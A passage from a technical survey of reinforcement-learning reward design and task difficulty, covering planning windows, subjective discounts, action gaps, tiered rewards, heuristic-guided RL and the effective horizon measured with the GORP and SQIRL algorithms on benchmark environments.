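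A small reward inside the window can do more harm than a tie. Suppose bumping into the wall in state 1 of the corridor earns 0.01. Moving right is still optimal, but a planner that computes only three steps ahead counts only the 0.01 rewards, so it bumps into the wall forever.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that a fixed window also overstates the difficulty of some tasks. If every optimal action gives an immediate reward of 1 and other actions give 0, W is 1. If the environment instead gives the total reward only at the end of the episode, W becomes T. But the long-run value of every action is unchanged, and a learner that finishes its episodes still sees higher totals after better actions.

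The two corridors with 20 states both have a reward horizon of 20, although a move left takes the learner back one state in the first and all the way to the start in the second. The exponential bound of 2²⁰, or about a million, sequences is realistic for the second corridor, where random play takes about 2.1 million steps to find the exit, but far too pessimistic for the first.

Kearns and colleagues note that their planner can account for rewards beyond the window by using an estimate of the value function, instead of zeros, at the bottom of its tree. In a deterministic task with a fixed window, this ranks plans exactly as shaping does when the same estimate is the potential, so it carries the same risk. If the planner used the state numbers as its estimate in the corridor, it would have to look 17 steps ahead instead of 4.

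## The smallest discount that still works, and the size of the action gap

A discount factor gives rewards less weight the further away they are, whereas a planning window counts them in full up to its edge and ignores the rest. A reward 20 steps away keeps 12% of its value with γ = 0.9 and about a millionth with γ = 0.5.

A lower discount speeds up learning because the values converge sooner. Value iteration, the standard way to compute V⋆, recalculates every state's value in each sweep from the values of the states that can follow it. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the error to 1% of its initial size therefore takes up to 459 sweeps with γ = 0.99, 44 with γ = 0.9 and 7 with γ = 0.5. Q-learning passes values backwards in a similar way, one step at a time.

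Lowering γ too far can change the best policy. Suppose state 1 of the corridor has a side door that gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the episode. The far exit is worth γ³ from there. This is 0.729 at γ = 0.9, so the learner should walk on, but only 0.125 at γ = 0.5, so the learner should take the side door. The best choice switches at about γ = 0.67, where γ³ = 0.3.

### Two ways to score a reward function

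Sowerby and colleagues treat the discount factor γ as part of the task, which the designer may not change. For each reward function, they consider the subjective discount, which is the smallest γ̃ for which the target policy is optimal at every discount from γ̃ up to the true γ. It is 0.67 for the corridor with the side door. The learner still uses γ, but they hope that a reward function that would suit a short-sighted learner also teaches a far-sighted one faster. Among the random reward functions on the lava grid, a low subjective discount was a reliable, though imperfect, sign of fast learning.

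The action gap is the difference in long-run value between the best and second-best action in a state. To score a whole reward function, Sowerby and colleagues take the smallest gap in any state. They also require a gap of at least 0.01 when they calculate subjective discounts, and this has a large effect on the results:

| Corridor reward | Smallest action gap at γ = 0.9 | Subjective discount | The same, with a gap of at least 0.01 |
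|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0729 | just above 0 | 0.24 |
| Original, divided by ten | 0.0073 | just above 0 | none |
| Shaped with V⋆ | 0.0729 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped with the state numbers | 0.0729 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Potential-based shaping lowers all action values in a state by the same amount, so it can't change an action gap. The reward shaped with the state numbers therefore has the same action gap as the V⋆-shaped one, but its subjective discount is close to the true 0.9. Dividing the original reward by ten shrinks the gap but doesn't change the plain subjective discount.

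The 0.86 comes from state 4 alone, because turning back there looks better at any lower discount. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) similarly notes that a handful of states can push the Blackwell discount factor very high. This is the level above which the optimal policy no longer changes. We can't tell from either number whether one state or every state requires a high discount.

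### A linear program and a chain of 60 states

Sowerby and colleagues combine the two measures in a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. The designer chooses a target policy and a value of γ̃. Solving the program gives rewards between −1 and 1 that make the target action better than every other action in every state by the widest possible margin. The margin must hold at both γ and γ̃. As in ExpRD, fixing the target policy makes every value linear in the rewards.

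The program checks only those two discounts, while the definition covers all the discounts in between. Suppose the target action brings rewards of 0.18, −0.9 and 1 over three steps, and the alternative brings no reward. The target action is better at discounts of 0 and 0.9, but worse between 0.3 and 0.6. The program would accept γ̃ = 0, although the true subjective discount is 0.6. The binary search the researchers use to measure subjective discounts could also miss such an interval.

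On the lava grid, the best random rewards had subjective discounts of around 0.55, while the program found rewards with a subjective discount of practically zero. These were −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for lava, compared with −0.04, 1 and −1 in the textbook version. Over 100,000 steps, the learner preferred the right action 88,364 times with the program's rewards and 83,666 times with the textbook ones, so it made 29% fewer mistakes with the program's rewards.

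The second test used a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95. The learner started at the left end and had to reach the right end.

| Reward function | Smallest action gap | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0.0024 | none |
| −1 for each step | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| Both | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |
| Both, plus equal subgoal rewards | not given | 0.9510 |
| Rising subgoal rewards | not given | 0.8232 |
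| A separate reward in every state | not given | 0.2128 |

The gaps in the first three rows arise because a wrong move in the first state delays the goal by one step. The goal is 59 steps away, so its reward is worth 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485 in the first state. A one-step delay reduces that by a twentieth, or 0.0024. With the step penalty instead, the delay adds one more penalty at the end of the path, which lowers the return by 0.0485. With both, the gap is the sum of the two.

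Without the requirement that the gap be at least 0.01, these three subjective discounts would all be just above 0, because moving right is best at any positive discount. The goal reward has no subjective discount because its gap stays below 0.01 at every discount. In the experiment, learning was about equally fast with the step penalty and the combination, and slower with the goal reward.

The subgoals were every third state, 19 in all. In the equal version, each subgoal gave −0.7 instead of the usual −1. The learner did worse with these subgoals than with the combination alone, probably because of a milder form of the problem that made the bicycle ride in circles. Stepping back and forth between a subgoal and its neighbour gives an average of −0.85 per step, while walking on gives −0.9 until the learner arrives. At γ = 0.95 walking on is still optimal, but if the subgoals are 3, 6, …, 57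 steps from the start, the smallest action gap is only about 0.0099. At γ = 0.94, stepping back and forth at the first subgoal would be better than walking on. This also explains how a subjective discount can be slightly above the true discount, since the reward just misses the required gap.

The program's subgoal rewards rise towards the goal, so each subgoal is worth more than the one before, and the learner was significantly faster with them. When every state could have its own reward, the program produced a jagged, rising profile with only negative values before the goal, so that no state on the way is worth staying in. A different dense reward, chosen to have an action gap close to 0, did much worse.

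On the lava grid, the researchers ran the program for a range of subjective discounts γ̃ and trained a learner on each result 5,000 times. Learning was fastest at an intermediate value, not the lowest. They suspect a form of regularisation, an effect that Jiang and colleagues found in planning (explained below). The analogy is loose, because the learner here uses the full discount throughout. A simpler explanation is that rewards which must also satisfy a very short-sighted learner leave less room for a wide action gap.

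### Step penalties and goal rewards

The advantage of step penalties has been known since *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993). Earlier work had concluded that Q-learning without prior knowledge often needs exponential time to reach a goal, even when actions have deterministic outcomes. Koenig and Simmons proved that a simple change to either the rewards or the starting values makes the time polynomial.

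A learner whose value table starts at zero wanders at random at first if the only reward is at the goal, as in the corridor. If each step instead carries a penalty of 1, the value of each action it tries drops below 0 while untried actions stay at 0, so it prefers actions it hasn't tried. It then reaches the goal in a number of steps at most proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

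In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons show that this can't be improved in general. They build a task in which each state has one action that leads forward and others that lead to each earlier state. In the worst case, any algorithm that starts without a map tries the forward action last in every state and needs at least (n³ − n)/6 steps for n states, or 1,330 steps for 20 states. An algorithm that builds a map as it explores can still do much better on some other tasks, where it needs about n² steps and Q-learning may need n³.

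The choice between the two rewards matters only because the table starts at zero. Giving each corridor state a potential of 1 and the exit a potential of 0 turns the goal reward into a step penalty, since an ordinary move then earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 and leaving earns 1 − 1 = 0. By Wiewiora's equivalence, a learner with this penalty and a table of zeros makes the same choices as one with the goal reward and a table of ones. Conversely, if the penalty is 1 per step and every entry starts at −10, an ordinary move leaves its entry unchanged, since −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, and the learner has as little to guide it as one with the goal reward and a table of zeros.

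The same calculation undermines the action gap as an explanation for the first two rows of the chain table. The step penalty's gap is 20 times as large because the step penalty is the goal reward with a constant potential added and everything multiplied by 20. A designer could get the same gap by raising the goal reward from 1 to 20, but a greedy learner that starts with a table of zeros would not reach the goal any sooner.

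### What a wide gap is good for

A wide action gap helps once the learner has rough estimates of the values. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) seeks to explain why learners often act almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. If every estimate in a state is off by less than half the gap, the best action still has the highest estimate. In the corridor, where the smallest gap is 0.0729, any table of estimates with errors below 0.036 produces the optimal policy. Where a gap is tiny, the learner may well choose wrongly, but a single wrong choice lowers the return only slightly.

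Farahmand turns this into a theorem for tasks with two actions. It assumes that, among the states an optimal policy visits, the share with a gap between 0 and t is at most c · t^ζ for every t. A large ζ means that small gaps are rare. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the average loss of the greedy policy is at most

2^(1 + ζ) · c · C · ε^(1 + ζ),

where C reflects how far other policies can stray from the states an optimal policy visits. With ζ = 0, halving the error halves the bound. With ζ = 1, it cuts the bound to a quarter. On a random walk along a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, the error after k sweeps of value iteration shrank like 0.95ᵏ, while the loss shrank roughly like 0.95 to the power 1.85k. Leaving constants aside, 50 sweeps reduce the error to 8% and the loss to 0.9%.

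This theorem depends on how the gaps are distributed, whereas the linear program uses only the smallest gap. A reward function with one tiny gap in a rarely visited state would therefore score poorly in the program, even though it would be fine by Farahmand's standard. The theorem also takes the estimates as given, so it doesn't help a learner that hasn't yet found the goal, which was the difficulty in comparing goal rewards with step penalties.

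### Rewards in tiers

The linear program needs the transition probabilities and the target policy. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, offer a rule that needs neither. The designer sorts the states into tiers, from worst to best, and gives every state in a tier the same reward. With three tiers (obstacles, background and goals), the rewards must satisfy

r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal.

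The middle term is the value of staying in the background forever. Reaching a goal has to be better than that, and hitting an obstacle has to be worse.

Ranking the states by common sense is often not enough to produce a good policy. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random reward functions for the lava grid that ranked lava below background and background below the goal. For 90.5% of them, the optimal policy reached the goal later or less often than some other policy, and the lava sooner or more often, with no compensating advantage. An example is −1 for lava, −0.9 for background and 0 for the goal. With γ = 0.9, wandering forever gives a return of −9, so the agent gets a higher return by falling into the lava than by wandering.

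Any reward that satisfies the inequality rules out such dominated policies, whatever the transition probabilities are. This guarantee is weaker than invariance, because two tiered rewards can still lead to different policies as long as neither policy is worse in every respect. For example, one policy might take a risky shortcut and the other a longer route.

With more than three tiers, each tier's reward must be less than the next tier's reward divided by 1 − γ, and none can be above zero. All the rewards then act as step penalties that get lighter towards the goal, much like the rising subgoals on the 60-state chain. In a grid where the learner had to collect four flags in order, Q-learning was fastest with tiered rewards. Using the same tiers as a potential for shaping was orders of magnitude slower than even a plain step penalty. The cause was again that the learner's table started at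 zero. Because the potentials were negative, a move within a tier earned a small bonus, so the learner kept repeating actions it had already tried. Very high starting values removed that handicap, but learning was still faster with tiered rewards.

Adding tiers usually helped, but only up to a point. With γ = 0.9, the penalty grows about tenfold from one tier to the next. Deep reinforcement learning usually needs rewards in a narrow range, so Zhou and colleagues scaled theirs to between −1 and 0. This left the rewards for the better tiers too close to zero for the network to distinguish. In a four-room grid, five tiers worked best, and each further increase slowed learning.

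### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

A short horizon can also improve the final policy, even though it makes the learner optimise the wrong quantity. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies a planner that estimates the transition probabilities from limited data and then computes the best policy for its estimated model. The policy is judged by the task's discount, γ_eval, but the planner may use a lower discount, γ.

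With γ = 0, the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in the estimated transitions don't affect its choice. As γ rises, more of the policy depends on those estimates. Jiang and colleagues count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, given the rewards. If no two actions tie for the highest immediate reward, only one policy qualifies at γ = 0. The number never falls as γ rises, and near γ = 1 it reaches at least |A|^(|S| − 2), where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner that chooses from a larger set is more likely to overfit, meaning that it picks a policy that only looks good because of chance errors in the data.

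Their bound on the loss has one term for each side of the trade. With n samples of every action in every state, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

R_max · (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] · √[ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n],

where |Π| is the number of policies just described. The first term is the cost of looking less far ahead, and it vanishes at γ = γ_eval. The second is the cost of trusting the data, and it grows with γ and shrinks with n. The best γ should therefore lie in between and rise as data accumulate.

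The bound explains the direction of the effect but is far too loose to use for choosing a discount. With ten states, two actions, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, planning at the full discount needs about 250,000 samples per action before the bound drops below the largest possible loss.

In 1,000 random tasks of that size, the effect appeared with between 5 and 50 recorded trajectories of ten steps each. The best γ rose with the amount of data and on average stayed well below 0.99. Cross-validation, which tests each candidate γ on data held back from the model, came close to the best choice at every amount of data. These tasks had random rewards in every state, so a short-sighted policy lost relatively little. It would lose more in a task with one distant reward.

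Planners based on neural networks show a similar pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) tests a planner that simulates the future with a learned model. With the model held fixed, the best planning horizon was 6 to 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, results on three of them were 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the planner's usual setting, because errors in the simulation build up with every step.

### Filling in the rest with a guess

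Lowering the discount throws away whatever lies far ahead. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a guess. Their method, HuRL, takes a function h(s) that estimates V⋆(s) and a number λ between 0 and 1. The learner trains on

- the reward r + (1 − λ) · γ · h(s′), where s′ is the next state;
- the discount λγ.

With λ = 1, this is the original task. With λ = 0, the learner considers only the next reward and the guessed value of the next state. During training, λ rises towards 1, so the learner relies on the guess early on and on its own experience later. If h is exactly V⋆, the action values equal those of the original task for any λ.

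Cheng and colleagues show that HuRL amounts to shaping the reward with h as the potential and then lowering the learner's discount to λγ. The subjective discount of the shaped reward is therefore the lowest discount HuRL can use without changing the best policy. With V⋆ as the guess, the corridor learner can start from λ = 0. With the state numbers as the guess, the discount can't go below 0.86, so λ must be at least 0.955 and HuRL can barely lower the discount.

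Their main theorem splits the loss of the learned policy into regret and bias. The regret measures how far the learner is from solving the reshaped task, which is easier when λ is small. The bias measures how much the reshaped task differs from the original, and it disappears at λ = 1. If h is within ε of V⋆ everywhere, up to an additive constant, the bias is at most ε · (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ε is about 35 at λ = 0.95 and 10,000 at λ = 0, so even a small error in h could make the policy of a very short-sighted learner much worse.

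That bound treats errors in either direction alike, but overestimates are worse. Cheng and colleagues call a guess improvable if, in each state, the best action's reward plus the discounted guess for the next state is at least the guess for the present one. The state numbers fail this test in state 4, where the best action gives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, less than the guess of 4. An improvable guess never exceeds the best value in the reshaped task, which removes one source of bias. Avoiding overestimates keeps a learner from pursuing values it can't obtain. This is compatible with the case for optimistic starting values, which serve the different purpose of making a learner try new actions.

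A guess at V⋆ can also be useful when it comes from a poor policy. In a ten-state chain with small distracting rewards, the values of a random policy made a better guess than those of a short-sighted policy, although the random policy collected less reward from the starting state. The random policy's values rose and fell in the same places as V⋆, and HuRL used them to find the optimal policy at λ = 0.5.

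On five simulated robot tasks, HuRL generally learned faster than the same algorithm without it, though the gain was minor on one task and it may have settled on a worse solution on another. Lowering the discount with h set to zero brought no improvement, so the information in h mattered. Using h for ordinary potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the changed scale of the values, to which the algorithm is sensitive, and to the full discount, which leaves the learner to work out long-term effects that h already covers. On a hopping robot, performance dropped when they held λ above 0.98, which suggests that the shorter horizon also contributed to HuRL's gains.

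### Long horizons in deep reinforcement learning

Shortening the horizon can help even when data are plentiful. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard methods using only recorded data, with up to a billion steps for each of four difficult simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the methods solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. A network 35 times larger didn't fix this.

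To find out why, they used a combination lock much like the corridor in which a wrong move leads back to the start. Each state has one correct action out of two, each step gives a reward of -1, and there is no discount. The records covered every action evenly, so exploration played no part. They compared ordinary Q-learning, whose targets contain one real reward followed by an estimate, with a version whose targets contain 64 real rewards followed by an estimate. The correct values are the same for both. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the ordinary version deteriorated faster. An error in one estimate carries over to the estimate before it, and the 64-step version has 1/64 as many estimates in that chain.

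Longer targets of this kind also helped on the robot tasks. The best results overall came from SHARSA, which also splits the policy into one part that chooses intermediate goals and another that reaches them. The reward function stayed the same throughout, so this source of difficulty also depends on how the learner builds its estimates, and the reward's subjective discount or action gap can't fully explain it.

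Shortening the horizon can also destroy information. Nidadala and Guthi (2026) prove this with small counterexamples in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In one, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 at every step, but taking it even once triggers a large penalty after the learner's window ends. A learner that adds up only the rewards inside the window will always choose the greedy action, however much data it has. In another, the first action decides the outcome, but the training segments all begin after that action and look identical.

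The greedy-action example applies to methods that ignore all rewards beyond a cutoff. The 64-step targets end in an estimate of the remaining value, so a late penalty can still affect the estimated values of earlier states, provided the learner can tell from its current state whether it has already taken the greedy action. Such an estimate can't fix the other example, because the records never show which first action led to which outcome.

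## Lookahead followed by random play: the effective horizon

A learner that looks only a few steps ahead needs an estimate of the rewards that come afterwards. In HuRL, a designer supplies this estimate. A learner can also make a crude one itself by acting at random until the episode ends and adding up the rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues found that these totals often identify the best action, even though random play usually performs terribly.

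### What random play reveals

The evidence comes from BRIDGE, the researchers' collection of 155 deterministic benchmark environments: 67 shortened Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds. Each has 3 to 18 actions and episodes of 10 to 200 steps. The researchers used a program to visit every reachable state in each environment and record every transition and reward, so they could calculate exact values.

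They then computed the action values of the policy that chooses every action with equal probability. In 104 of the 155 environments, always taking the action with the highest of these values was optimal. They also trained PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method with neural networks, for five million steps in each environment.

| Acting greedily on the random policy's values | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
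|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with this property and in 29% of those without it.

The four-state corridor also has this property. The table gives the average return when the learner makes one move and then chooses every later move by coin toss.

| State | Right, then random play | Left, then random play | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
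| 1 | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.247 | 0.177 |
| 3 | 0.641 | 0.302 | 0.339 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.425 | 0.575 |

These values are far below the optimal ones (moving right from state 1 has an optimal value of 0.729), but they rank the two moves correctly in every state. The one-step gap is zero in three of the four states.

### From an algorithm to a measure

Laidlaw and colleagues built a simple learning algorithm on this idea and called it GORP, for "greedy over random policy". It has two settings, k and m, and works forward from the start of the episode:

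1. From the current state, it tries every sequence of k actions.
2. It plays each sequence m times, each time continuing with random actions until the episode ends, and averages the total rewards.
3. It takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average and fixes that action permanently.
4. It moves on to the next time step and repeats the process.

Because the environment is deterministic, the learner can always get back to the current state by repeating the actions it has fixed.

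With A actions and T steps per episode, GORP makes T decisions. Each requires Aᵏ sequences, m playouts per sequence and up to T steps per playout. The total is T² · Aᵏ · m, which is the same as

T² · A^(k + log_A m).

The exponent is the effective horizon H, the smallest value of k + log_A m_k over all k, where m_k is the smallest number of playouts that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy with lookahead k. One more step of lookahead increases the computation as much as multiplying the number of playouts by A.

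In the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than trying half of all complete action sequences, which takes about T · Aᵀ / 2 steps. The effective horizon H replaces T in the exponent, so the further H is below T, the easier the task is than the worst case. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every H, there are tasks with an effective horizon of at most H on which any algorithm needs on the order of Aᴴ steps.

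Lookahead is needed when random play ranks the actions wrongly. Write P₁(s, a) for the average return of action a followed by random play. Each further step of lookahead replaces one random choice with the best one:

P_(k+1)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · max P_k(s′, a′).

A task is k-QVI-solvable if acting greedily on P_k is always optimal. (QVI stands for Q-value iteration, and the original papers write Qᵏ for P_k.) The 104 environments in the top row of the first table are 1-QVI-solvable.

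In the corridor, the k that GORP needs depends on the reward for taking the side door in state 1. If the reward is 0.3, k = 1 is enough, because moving right and then playing at random is worth 0.311. If the reward is 0.5, the longer walk is still better, at 0.729, but random play turns back so often that a short lookahead undervalues it. Moving right is then worth 0.381 with k = 1, 0.422 with k = 2 and 0.535 with k = 3, so GORP needs three steps of lookahead. The reward horizon is 4 in both cases.

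A smaller immediate reward can also make random play useless. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which one sequence of T actions pays 1 at the end, while a different first action pays 0.75 immediately and nothing later. The immediate reward looks better at every lookahead depth k below T.

### How many playouts are enough

A single playout gives a very noisy estimate. In state 1 of the corridor, the returns after the two moves differ by 0.055 on average, but individual returns vary much more. GORP needs about 90 playouts of each move to pick the better one 95% of the time, according to the formula used earlier for noisy rewards.

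Laidlaw and colleagues bound this number for tasks without negative rewards. The total from any playout then lies between 0 and V⋆(s), and its variance is at most P_k(s, a) · V⋆(s). Averaging m playouts divides the variance by m. For a reliable choice, the result must be small compared with Δ_k(s)², where Δ_k(s) is the difference between the highest and next-highest values of P_k in the state. This gives

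H_k ≤ k + log_A [the largest value of P_k(s, a) · V⋆(s) / Δ_k(s)²] + log_A [6 · ln(2TAᵏ)],

where H_k is the effective horizon with lookahead fixed at k and the largest value is over actions and the states that optimal policies visit. The fraction plays the same role as the square of Laud and DeJong's variance-mean ratio, but the noise comes from the learner's own random play, not from the environment.

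This fraction differs between the two 20-state corridors, even though they have the same reward horizon. With γ = 0.9, k = 1 and episodes long enough that the time limit doesn't matter, the fraction is about 23,000 when a move left takes the learner back one state and about 5.2 million when it takes the learner back to the start.

With a discount, playouts need not run to the end of the episode. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) uses random play to train models that learn new tasks from examples in their input. If rewards are at most B in size and the best action leads by at least κ under random play, it is enough to count rewards for N further steps, where

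N > log_γ [κ(1 − γ) / 2B] − 1.

For state 1 of the corridor, this gives 55 steps. Stopping there can't reverse the ranking of the actions under random play, but that ranking has to be correct already.

### Dense, sparse and delayed rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the measure with three reward schemes for the same kind of task. For example, a task with 20 moves and two choices at each has about a million possible sequences. Only one is fully correct, and a learner that makes a mistake can't get back to it.

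- With sparse rewards, the correct sequence pays 1 at the end and everything else pays 0.
- With dense rewards, every correct move pays 1 immediately until the first mistake.
- With delayed rewards, the learner earns the same total as with dense rewards, but the environment pays all of it at the end.

The next table shows GORP's position at the first move, with k = 1 and no discount.

| Rewards | One-step gap | Average return after the right move | Average return after the wrong move | Playouts of each action needed | Effective horizon |
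|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0 | 1/524,288 | 0 | about 240,000 | about 19 |
| Dense | 1 | about 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed | 0 | about 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With sparse rewards, random play almost never finds the one rewarded sequence, so the effective horizon is nearly as long as the episode. With dense rewards, one playout of each action is enough to identify the right move at every step, because the right move always earns at least 1 more than the wrong one. GORP then needs 20² × 2 = 800 steps, compared with about 190 million for sparse rewards.

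Delaying the rewards doesn't affect GORP, because it compares total rewards at the end of each playout, and a learner that gets one more move right still ends with a total at least 1 higher. But with the delay, the one-step gap is zero at every move except the last, as with sparse rewards. The planning window, which ignores later rewards, rises from 1 to 20.

One-step gaps therefore can't measure difficulty on their own. They are the same for the first 19 moves of a task that takes 800 steps and one that takes 190 million. So are h-step gaps whenever the window ends before the rewards arrive. Delay does not make a task hard if partial success still earns a higher total, which fits Vastola and Rajan's finding that delay added only a short phase of learning.

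This conclusion depends on how the learner uses its experience. For a tabular one-step Q-learner, the one-step gap does reflect a real difference in difficulty. Such a learner would struggle with the delayed version because the final reward spreads back only one table entry per visit, so it has to return to the same state, and there are 524,288 possible states at that depth. With dense rewards, it finds the correct action after at most one mistake at each move.

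### Comparison with other measures

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon against PPO and DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network. They counted the steps that each algorithm needed to find an optimal policy, then compared these counts with the bound T² · Aᴴ and with four other bounds:

- the worst case;
- the covering length, the number of episodes before random play has probably tried every action in every state;
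- the planning window W, which gives T² · Aᵂ;
- a bound of S · A · T steps for optimistic learners, where S is the number of states.

Rank correlation measures how well a bound orders the environments by difficulty. The median error is the typical factor between the bound and the actual number of steps. Both cover only environments that the algorithm solved.

| Predictor | Rank correlation, PPO | Median error, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Median error, DQN |
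|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 0.15 | 55 billion |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 0.27 | 3.9 million |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 0.58 | 80,000 |
| Optimistic learners | 0.26 | 20 | 0.31 | 31 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 0.74 | 67 |
| Steps GORP actually needed | 0.79 | 7.3 | 0.65 | 11 |
| Steps the other algorithm needed | 0.77 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 2.3 |

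The effective horizon ranks environments by difficulty for PPO slightly better than DQN's results do. The optimistic bound is closer in absolute terms but is a poor guide to which environments are harder. With the best cut-off, the effective horizon also predicted whether PPO would succeed within five million steps with 86% accuracy, compared with 61% for always guessing success.

Laidlaw and colleagues calculated these figures by using the full tables to get tighter limits on GORP's chance of a mistake. They did not use the formula with the gap, which they found to be often very loose. In an empty 5 × 5 grid world with a limit of 100 steps, a simple formula for goal tasks gives an H of at most 8.52, while the detailed calculation gives less than 1.64. These values correspond to about 116 million and 61,000 steps.

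The effective horizon is shorter than the planning window in 82% of the environments. In the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, the window is 44 steps and the calculated effective horizon is about 8. PPO and DQN each solved it in fewer than 1.5 million steps. In Pong limited to 100 steps, the effective horizon is longer than the window, at 70 steps compared with 25. GORP needs at least 42 steps of lookahead there before random play ranks the actions correctly.

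### Shaping and the limits of random play

Laidlaw and colleagues describe shaping as a way to turn sparse rewards into dense ones, and report that the effective horizon predicts its effects. But if the final potential is always zero, as strict invariance requires, shaping adds the same number to the total of every playout from a given state. GORP then makes the same choices as it would without shaping, so the effective horizon can't change, even if the potential is V⋆.

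In the sparse 20-move task, shaping with V⋆ gives the first mistake an immediate reward of −1 and every correct move a reward of 0. A one-step Q-learner that starts from a table of zeros then makes at most 20 mistakes. The planning window drops to 1, but the effective horizon stays at about 19. This is the reverse of the delayed task, because the one-step gaps are perfect but a learner that only compares complete returns gains nothing from the shaping. Canonaco and colleagues' result for simple policy-gradient learners is consistent with this, since shaping only subtracts a baseline for those learners.

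The shaping experiment used 77 variants of the MiniGrid worlds. The potentials were the negative distance to the goal, the number of open doors and the number of objects picked up. The method as described added the next state's potential minus the current state's at every step, without setting the final potential to zero. A random playout that ended near the goal therefore scored higher than one that ended far away. Only this final potential could change the effective horizon, because the intermediate potentials cancel when the rewards are summed.

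The researchers compared the predicted change in learning time with the actual change:

| Predictor | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Median error, PPO | Median error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 0.35 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Planning window | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.1 | 12 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The effective horizon was the better predictor for PPO, and the planning window was much better for DQN. A plausible reason is that PPO relies more on returns over many steps, while DQN learns from one reward and an estimate of the return that follows. Neither algorithm works purely in one of these ways. Both also used a discount of 0.99 in these worlds, so the potentials did not cancel exactly.

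The last row weakens the claim that the effective horizon accurately predicts the effect of shaping. The bounds that ignore rewards always predict no change, so their typical error is the typical change in learning time, a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. Both measures had larger typical errors than these bounds, so they tended to get the size of the effect wrong. The comparison also left out every case in which the algorithm failed either with shaping or without it, including those where it succeeded only with shaping.

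The effective horizon can also be calculated with playouts from a trained policy instead of random ones. Laidlaw and colleagues also started PPO in 82 environments from policies trained on human play or on other game levels. They recalculated the effective horizon with those policies and report that it accurately predicted the change in learning time. Like the criterion in ExpAdaRD, the measure can therefore depend on the learner's policy.

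### What the measure needs and leaves out

Calculating the effective horizon requires a full table of the environment. Building and analysing one took up to five days and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the researchers left out any environment with more than 100 million states. The same table is enough to calculate the optimal policy directly, so the measure explains why a task was easy or hard but is little use for choosing a reward in advance.

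Running GORP does not require the table, but it means solving the task by trial and error. In seven full-length Atari games, with k = 1 and the number of playouts tuned for each game, GORP did better than both PPO and DQN in two games and better than one of them in three more. This suggests that the results are not limited to short episodes.

GORP also learns each time step separately, so it can't reuse a skill from one step at another. In Pong limited to 30 steps, it needed more than 80 million training steps, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the neural networks in PPO and DQN learned how to hit the ball and then reused that skill in each rally.

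### Environments with chance

In an environment with random transitions, GORP can't repeat its fixed actions and expect to reach the same state. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replace its averages with predictions from a neural network. Their algorithm, SQIRL ("shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning"), also fixes its policy one time step at a time:

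1. It follows the policy fixed so far, then acts at random to the end, and repeats this for m episodes.
2. It trains a network to predict the return of random play from a state and an action.
3. It adds k − 1 steps of lookahead, each time training the network to predict a reward plus the best predicted value of the next state.
4. It fixes the greedy policy for the current time step and moves on to the next.

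This version can generalise, because a network can evaluate a state it has never seen from similar ones. It also separates exploration from learning, since the learner always explores at random after the steps it has fixed.

The definition of the effective horizon changes as well. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the stochastic version is the smallest value over k of

k + log_A (1 / Δ_k²),

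where Δ_k is now the smallest difference in any state at any time, and only values of k for which the task is k-QVI-solvable count. This needs no reference to GORP, but it can be much more pessimistic. For the dense and delayed 20-move tasks, it gives 9.6 instead of 1, because each correct move is worth only a twentieth of the total.

To come within ε of the best return, SQIRL needs a number of steps proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

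k · T³ · c^(2(k − 1)) · A^H · D / ε.

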